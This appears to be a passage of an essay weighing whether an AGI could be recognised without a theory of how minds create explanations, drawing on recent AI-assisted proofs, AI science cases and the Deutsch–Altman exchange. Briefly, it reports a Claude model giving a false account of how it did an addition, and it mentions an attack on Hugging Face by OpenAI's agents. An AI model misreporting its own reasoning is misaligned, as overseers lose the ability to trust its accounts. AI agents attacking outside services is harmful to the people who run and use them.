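On 6 November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture about quantum computers. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that David Turturean built the research system, gave it the problem and checked the results. The system ran an Anthropic model, which UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* identifies as Fable 5.2. It had a complete proof on the third day. The proof builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David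 Reimer. Its key step is a new inequality, which the system derived by using determinants to match up strings of bits.

Four researchers at Stanford who had proved a special case in August wrote a detailed explanation of the new proof. They said it combines known ideas in an entirely new and more complicated way, according to 72news.ru's (2026) summary of New Scientist's coverage. Lovett thought mathematicians could use its techniques in other work. Ambainis had given up hope of solving the problem himself.

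This is a stronger case than Navier–Stokes for the engineering-first camp. People chose the question and supplied the background, but the reports describe no human strategy that the machine merely completed. The result is also some sort of explanation of why random inputs can't yield an exponential speed-up, since it shows that there is always an influential bit for an ordinary computer to read. But Aaronson and Ambainis had worked out that reason in 2008, and the machine proved that it holds.

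### Who has checked the proofs

On 20 November Alpöge claimed to have proved a still more famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from its estimated value. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, he chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. He wrote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". The same day, he and Buckmaster claimed that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force.

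An earlier article, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the Riemann proof. The later article says that nobody outside the two teams has reported confirming that the formal statement matches the real problem. Both may be right, because Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement expresses the problem mathematicians had in mind.

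This is how the main claims stood as of December 2026:

| Result | Software check | Human check | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's five Erdős solutions | Lean | Bloom examined them and wrote informal summaries | Full accounts by specialists |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, with an outside force | Lean | Mathematicians broadly accept it, according to NPR | A complete human reading, at least in September |
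| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean for many | Varies by paper | Checks on the results without Lean proofs |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | Two versions of Lean's checker | Aaronson thinks it correct but doesn't fully understand it | Peer review |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean | James Maynard of Oxford is 98 or 99 per cent sure | Reported outside confirmation of the formal statement |
| Navier–Stokes, with no outside force | Lean, in part | None reported outside the team | A numerical certificate the proof depends on |

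The physicist Gregory Eyink made the comment about human reading in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. For Aaronson–Ambainis, Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) also reports that no machine has checked the paper that accompanies the code, and that one of its theorems relies on a result by other mathematicians that nobody has put into Lean.

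Even with these gaps, dismissing the whole list would be unreasonable, because a formal proof is stronger evidence than most new mathematics has when it first appears.

### A proof that teaches nobody anything

Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands, partly because it doesn't show which steps are important and which are routine. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, Campante asks whether a theorem has been proved if no human can understand the proof.

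Human understanding is the wrong test for the dispute about AGI. Nautilus's *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), by Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer, compares a superintelligent machine to visiting aliens whose knowledge might take us generations to learn. If the aliens' explanations were good, our slowness to learn them wouldn't make those explanations any worse. Likewise, a badly written proof can contain an excellent idea.

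It is harder to tell whether a machine has an explanation or only a long series of valid steps. Success at a task isn't enough to show this, since one network predicted orbits without finding gravity. A better sign is whether the knowledge is useful elsewhere, as the idea of a tilted globe is in both Sydney and Tromsø. Lovett's remark about reusable techniques is evidence of this kind. Bloom's restatement of the Erdős disproof is too, because he could hardly have restated an argument that contained no idea.

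Been Kim of Google DeepMind looked inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess, for concepts that were new to people. According to 72news.ru's summary of an MIT Technology Review book extract, she first checked that a weaker network could learn the concepts, then showed grandmasters positions in which AlphaZero had used them. The grandmasters got better at solving such positions, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the concepts. So training had produced something people could learn from, although no one had designed it and the program gave no explanation. Kim accepts that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, where researchers have to be able to explain a method to their colleagues.

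### Enzymes, yeast and stolen tails

Deutsch's argument should be at its best in empirical science, where no proof checker can settle which explanation is right.

The most publicised recent case is disputed. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If the group is right, people had found the system and at least some of the facts about it before Claude took part. Claude might have offered a new account of what the enzymes do, or only organised the group's findings. To know which, we would need to see everything the group gave Claude and what Claude proposed in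 return. Until then, the case is weak evidence for either camp.

Two older cases are better candidates for a machine-made explanation. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robot that studied yeast. Biologists knew that certain reactions take place in yeast but not which genes are responsible. Adam used a model of yeast's chemistry and a database of genes from other organisms to guess which gene made which enzyme. It then chose experiments, grew the yeast and measured the results, and people later confirmed its conclusions by hand. Its findings were new. But King's team had decided in advance that every guess would have the form "this gene makes that enzyme", so Adam couldn't have proposed revising the idea of a gene.

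The other case involves Google's AI co-scientist, a group of LLM agents that propose and rank hypotheses. In early 2025 José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it why certain pieces of DNA turn up in many different species of bacteria. His team had spent years on the question and hadn't yet published its answer. Within two days the system proposed the same answer, that these pieces of DNA use tails from different viruses to get into different bacteria. This answer explains how something happens, and nobody had given the system a list of acceptable answers.

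New Scientist soon reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same team about how this DNA steals tails from viruses. The researchers had assumed then that the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, which had held them back. The system may have succeeded because it did not rely on that assumption. This is still a respectable way to make a discovery, since people often get stuck on something they take for granted. But Penadés chose the question, most of the answer was already in print, and his team had already done the experiments that showed which proposal was right.

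These cases make it hard to argue that machines can't produce explanatory hypotheses at all. But none of them includes a new theory on the scale of germ theory or the tilted globe, one that introduces a concept, accounts for facts nobody had connected, and answers a question the machine raised itself. As of December 2026, there was no well-documented and undisputed example of a machine producing such a theory.

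Anthropic's October report on quantum circuits describes a task like AlphaEvolve's, because the resources a circuit needs can be measured. According to Infobae, Claude worked almost without human help and designed circuits that improved on the best published ones, in some cases cutting the resources needed by a factor of ten or more.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research whose results can't be checked automatically. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the model and extra money for processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a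 leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault they met. Most of the colleagues the team polled beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both reviewers noticed that the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own, so poor guesses weren't the main cause of the failure. The agents also got criticism by having other copies of the model review their drafts. These copies never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later.

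The agents handled criticism poorly. They narrowed their claims and added caveats, but didn't rethink the experiments. This resembles a habit Popper complained about, saving a theory by trimming it until nothing can refute it. The agents also gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to show much. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other concluded from a few failed signals that no signal of that kind could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy.

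The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew they were reading a machine's work on a question they had answered in their own way. GPT-5.6 Sol failed similarly when one experiment was repeated with it, but Astra, which did far better than Sol on Chollet's games, wasn't part of the study. The result fits the missing-idea view better than Deutsch's. An agent that can't tell when a line of work has gone wrong needs something like the value function Sutskever described, and it isn't obvious that a philosopher would have to invent it.

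### Lemmas that nobody asked for

A supporter of Deutsch can accept every proof in the table, because people had stated the conjectures in advance and the answers could be checked. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their own benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt's remark that finding the statements of crucial lemmas, the smaller results on the way to a theorem, is often much harder than proving them.

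Litt's remark also supports the other side. The system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture had to come up with an inequality that no one had written down, see that it would be useful, and prove it. It was finding new problems within the fixed problem, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a system trained on testable objectives can never find new problems. In May, OpenAI disproved another Erdős conjecture, about points a fixed distance apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls that result an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics.

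The engineering-first camp still has to show that the skill carries over to subjects without a proof checker like Lean. A useless lemma wastes only some computing time, because the checker will reject any bad proof. A scientist may not find out for years that a concept is useless, and the agents in Kirgis's study did poorly when they had to judge for themselves. Deutsch's case therefore looks weakest on whether machines can have new ideas while pursuing a goal, and strongest on whether they can decide which goals are worth having.

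An argument that relies on what machines haven't done yet may soon be out of date. In September 2025 Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, a machine had proved his own conjecture and drafted the paper. In 2016 Henry Yuen left open a problem about players who share quantum particles: how quickly does their chance of winning many games at once fall as the number of games grows? In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he recalls trying GPT-5.5 on the problem without much progress. About a month later, OpenAI announced a proof by an internal model.

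Physical Superintelligence now wants AI to pose new questions in quantum computing and pure mathematics as well as answer old ones. Posing new questions would come closer to what Deutsch is asking for. He has discussed with Altman whether a machine's solution to quantum gravity would convince him.

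## Whether an AGI could be recognised without the theory

Whether such a solution should convince anyone else depends partly on what they mean by AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Deutsch means a program that can create explanations and chooses its own objectives. He counts any such program as a person, because he thinks Popper's argument implies that all thinkers must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way.

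A machine could meet either definition without meeting the other. Most paid work doesn't require new explanations, so a system could drive lorries, keep accounts and answer customers better than people do without producing an original idea. Deutsch wants an AGI to be a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", which might be no use to an employer because it could refuse to work.

Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* mentions a third definition, from an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which an AGI is a system that can generate up to $100 billion in profit. This criterion is easy to check but has little to do with minds. Alphabet made about that much profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and people did not take this as evidence that its search engine could think.

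### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results. The abilities are grouped into ten areas, each worth 10 points.

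| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The breakdown of the scores is more useful than the total. Neither model could store new long-term memories, which is the gap in continual learning that Hassabis and Sutskever worry about, and a later model could score 90 in total and still have this gap.

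The one ability Deutsch cares about, creating explanations, is almost missing from the list. The closest item is fluency in coming up with ideas, which is worth 4 of the 100 points and belongs to memory retrieval. The gap is partly due to how psychologists built the theory, which was by studying how people's scores differ and which scores rise and fall together. That method can't detect an ability that everyone has in full, because such an ability produces no differences in scores. Deutsch thinks everyone has the full ability to create explanations. If he is right, the theory is a poor guide to the abilities that all people share.

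### Who created the knowledge?

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that the judge in a Turing test has to work out who created the knowledge in the answers. If the programmers did, the program isn't an AGI, however well it talks. So he thinks the verdict on a program will "always depend on explanations of how it works". He retells a story from the early 1980s, when some students invited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter to question what they said was a program called Nicolai. Hofstadter received surprisingly good answers and came up with theories about how the program worked, but the students were typing the answers themselves.

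An LLM makes this harder because its answers draw on the writing of millions of people, and no judge knows all of it. A few lines of instructions from people can make it harder still. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program and then picked the one they thought was human. They picked GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to act like a shy young person who knew internet culture, but only 36 per cent of the time without that instruction.

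Failing a test also wouldn't show that a program can't think. Deutsch points out that an AGI could refuse to display its abilities. On his account of prehistory, nearly everyone could think, but a judge looking for new ideas would have failed them. Deutsch considers this kind of mistake serious because he thinks AGIs should have full human rights.

He suggests that nobody could prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think, short of running it. This property might seem to avoid the need for behavioural tests, but much simpler programs have it too. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers greater than 2 and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is certainly not a person, yet nobody has been able to prove that it will never stop.

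One reply is that we recognise one another as thinkers from behaviour, without a theory of creativity. Turing made this point in 1950 when he wrote that, instead of arguing endlessly over whether other people think, we usually adopt the "polite convention" that everyone does.

In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch says we know that people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that thinking is mainly choosing motivations rather than turning them into actions. This is partly convincing. When a child recites a good poem, we ask where it came from, and we know enough about children, schools and books to guess. We also know that other people have brains like ours. We have no such background knowledge about a new kind of machine.

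But this knowledge is about where ideas come from, not how minds create them. A teacher can catch a plagiarist by finding the source, without a theory of creativity. Engineers can similarly search a model's training text, as OpenAI did for sums that GPT-3 had solved. The search is harder when an answer combines ideas from many places, but the difficulty is in finding evidence. If judges need only the history of an idea, they can recognise at least some AGIs without the theory Deutsch says is missing.

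### The exchange in Berlin

On 24 September 2025, Altman visited the publisher Axel Springer's Berlin headquarters to collect an award. According to Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you*, the company's head, Mathias Döpfner, asked him about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, then surprised him with a live link to its author in Oxford.

Deutsch had brought up Einstein and general relativity, which led to Altman's question. As Windows Central quotes him, Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that in a few years GPT-8 "figured out quantum gravity", a theory that reconciles gravity with quantum physics. GPT-8 could also tell the story of how it had done this, which problems it had been thinking about and "why it decided to work on that", but it "still just looked ...". Altman asked whether that would be enough to convince him. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions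 Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes."

Windows Central's headline omits the story, which is half the test. Nobody has a correct theory of quantum gravity, so GPT-8 couldn't have found one in its training text. Producing the theory therefore addresses the worry about who created the knowledge, while the story addresses whether the program chose the problem. Without the story, GPT-8 might have worked on quantum gravity only because someone told it to, as OpenAI's staff told the agents to work on Navier–Stokes.

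The answer mostly fits what Deutsch had said before. He wrote in 2019 that we'll know an AGI when we see one, and his brain in a vat argument against defining thought by behaviour did not rule out using behaviour as evidence. The answer fits less well with his demand for an explanation of how the program works. GPT-8's story is more output from the program, and in Altman's example nobody needs to understand the program itself. Deutsch can reasonably say that the story explains where the knowledge came from, but then he needs much less than a theory of how minds create explanations.

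It also fits awkwardly with his claim that programmers will have to give up training towards testable objectives, since a GPT-8 would presumably come from that kind of training. Deutsch didn't say he expected one to succeed, and he could consistently think that none will, but he did accept that success would convince him.

Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of other subjects, so it might not be general. This is right by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, since such a model could still be unable to store a memory. Deutsch would reply that anything able to create one deep explanation has made the jump to universality and could in principle create any other. His willingness to accept a single achievement as evidence of AGI therefore depends on his theory of what minds are. Someone who thinks a system can have one ability without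 the others should ask for evidence of those other abilities too.

### Checking the theory and the story

Altman's example also assumes that GPT-8 "really did solve" quantum gravity. Physicists expect quantum gravity to have large effects at particle energies around 10¹⁵ times higher than the Large Hadron Collider reaches, so they may not be able to test a solution directly for a very long time.

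Science has had such delays before. In his interview with the quantum computing pioneer Michael Nielsen, Dwarkesh Patel recalls that Aristarchus put the Sun at the centre in the third century BC. His critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift as the Earth moves. They do, but nobody measured the shift until 1838. Nielsen adds that even a clear experimental result can leave people unsure what it refutes. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for a wind of ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, and found none. The result ruled out some theories of the ether but not others, and Michelson believed in the ether for the rest of his life.

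So judges of GPT-8's theory would at first have to rely on argument. They could ask whether it contradicts itself, whether it yields both general relativity and quantum theory in the right conditions, and how many of its details someone could change without spoiling it. Physicists already criticise each other's theories this way. But they often disagree, and Deutsch holds a minority view about quantum theory, so he might be convinced long before or long after his colleagues.

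A system's account of how it reached an answer also needs checking. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do, which was plausible but not what it had done.

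People's stories aren't fully reliable either. Nielsen says that Einstein was later unsure whether he had known about Michelson and Morley's paper when he developed special relativity. Unlike historians, investigators studying a machine can record every step and run the system again with something changed. If GPT-8's explanation was that a puzzle about black holes had led it to quantum gravity, they could remove the puzzle and see whether it still turned to quantum gravity. They wouldn't need a theory of creativity to do this, but OpenAI would have to share its records.

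### Knowing only what Einstein knew

Hassabis has proposed training a system on what people knew up to about 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Nobody would have to wait centuries to judge the result. Hassabis, too, wants an AGI to invent hypotheses as well as prove them, and he has asked whether a system that plays Go brilliantly could have invented the game.

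General relativity is a good choice because the observations did so little to suggest it. Mercury's orbit slowly swings round, and astronomers in 1911 could explain all but about 43 arcseconds of this movement per century, roughly an eightieth of a degree. In 1894 Asaph Hall had shown how to get rid of the discrepancy by changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016. A learner scored on Mercury's position would have had no reason to look further. (Measurements of the Moon's motion later ruled Hall's law out.)

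Einstein's theory gives the extra swing per orbit, in radians, as

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where GM is the strength of the Sun's gravity, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to about 5.0 × 10⁻⁷, and over the 415 orbits in a century it adds up to 43 arcseconds. Astronomers and physicists had already measured every quantity in the formula. Hall chose his exponent to fit Mercury, while Einstein had no number left to choose.

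Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, uses the same case in *LLMs can't jump* to argue that current AI lacks a mechanism for abduction, the guessing of new explanatory hypotheses. He accepts that generative AI has mastered statistical pattern matching and is quickly mastering formal proof. But he argues that the theory of creativity as data compression can't account for discoveries made when data were scarce, and Hall's exponent shows why, since it was a very short patch. Saying that AI lacks a mechanism for abduction may be too strong, because Google's co-scientist proposed how DNA gets into different bacteria, though it started with much of the answer.

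Hassabis's experiment has the same difficulty with input as the Turing test. In June 1911 Einstein published a paper predicting that starlight would bend by 0.83 arcseconds as it passed the Sun, about half the correct figure. He derived this from his idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects. A system trained on everything up to the end of 1911 would already have that idea, while one trained only up to 1906 would have to find it. The people running the experiment also know the answer, and could give it away by how they word the question or by which of a thousand attempts they choose to read.

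*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a formal procedure for checking whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs, such as relativity, evolution or quantum mechanics. The examiners consider which experiments people could have done in the period, and tell the system when one would have been impossible. This is fairer than giving the system only the data that happened to exist, but it creates another leak. A system that asked for photographs of stars near an eclipsed Sun could learn that the figure of 0.83 was wrong four or more years before any person did.

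*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the kind of model such an experiment needs. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained only on text written before 1931. One early test measured how surprising the model found New York Times descriptions of events from different decades, including decades after its training text ends. That test measures anticipation rather than the ability to invent a theory, and talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test because general relativity was already well known by 1930. Researchers could instead give such a model the question David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed in 1928, whether a mechanical procedure could decide every statement in formal logic. Turing answered it in 1936 by working out what calculation is, without needing new observations.

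If a model trained only on old text failed, the result would be hard to interpret, because there is far less old text than new, and a model trained on so little may be weak at everything. Success would be strong evidence that training can yield new explanations, but if the examiners supplied the problem, it would not show that the model can choose one itself.

### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

In September 2026 this question began to apply to an existing model, Astra. At a preview for important customers, Altman said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called that "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). ARC Prize, whose games Astra had played very well, declined to call it an AGI.

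These two positions are compatible. Altman was talking about invention, and Astra's use of matrices to disprove Erdős's conjecture is a fair example. ARC Prize was talking about the open-endedness of the real world, which neither its games nor a list of conjectures captures.

Under OpenAI's charter, whether Astra is an AGI depends on how well it does most paid work, much of which lasts for months and involves other people. Altman's remark that LLMs are much worse than people at very long tasks requiring judgement suggests that Astra falls short. If Astra, like earlier LLMs, stores nothing new in its parameters after training, and developers count its saved notes as a workaround, it can score at most 90 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Astra's best-documented discoveries don't settle whether it is an AGI by Deutsch's definition, because people chose all the problems.

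Better measurements would help with the first two verdicts, but they would help with Deutsch's only if they covered what the system does when nobody has given it a goal. Companies have little commercial reason to test this, and after the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents they have a good safety reason to be careful. An AGI of Deutsch's kind could therefore go unnoticed for a while because its owners only ever gave it tasks.

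### What would refute the theory-first view

A single AGI built without the theory would refute the claim that nobody can build one without it. No number of failures can refute the engineering-first view that some amount of building and testing will produce an AGI, just as no search of finitely many lakes can refute the claim that a green swan exists somewhere. By Popper's standards, the theory-first view is therefore bolder.

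Supporters of the claim that AGI requires a new philosophical theory of knowledge could still protect it from any counterexample. They could deny that the machine is an AGI, though Deutsch's answer in Berlin makes this difficult for him in at least one case. They could also say that the builders must have had the theory, perhaps without realising it. Many AI systems already propose answers and reject the bad ones, so someone could always claim that their designers had borrowed from Popper.

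Deutsch's original argument offers a way to rule out this second defence. He wanted a theory that programmers could use to work out whether a program can create explanations before running it. If a machine's builders can learn what it can do only by running it and asking it questions, they didn't have that theory.

A system trained in roughly the present way would be a counterexample if it picked a question nobody had given it and answered it with an explanation that isn't in its training text. Other researchers would have to find the explanation hard to vary and see it survive tests it could have failed, and the system's account of why it chose the question would have to match the records. The question could be much smaller than quantum gravity, such as a minor puzzle in the biology of yeast. Some people would still doubt so small a case, and they might fairly ask for several more in unrelated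 subjects. But if GPT-8 chooses quantum gravity for itself and solves it, and OpenAI's engineers are as surprised as everyone else, then by the standard Deutsch accepted in Berlin the theory wasn't a prerequisite.
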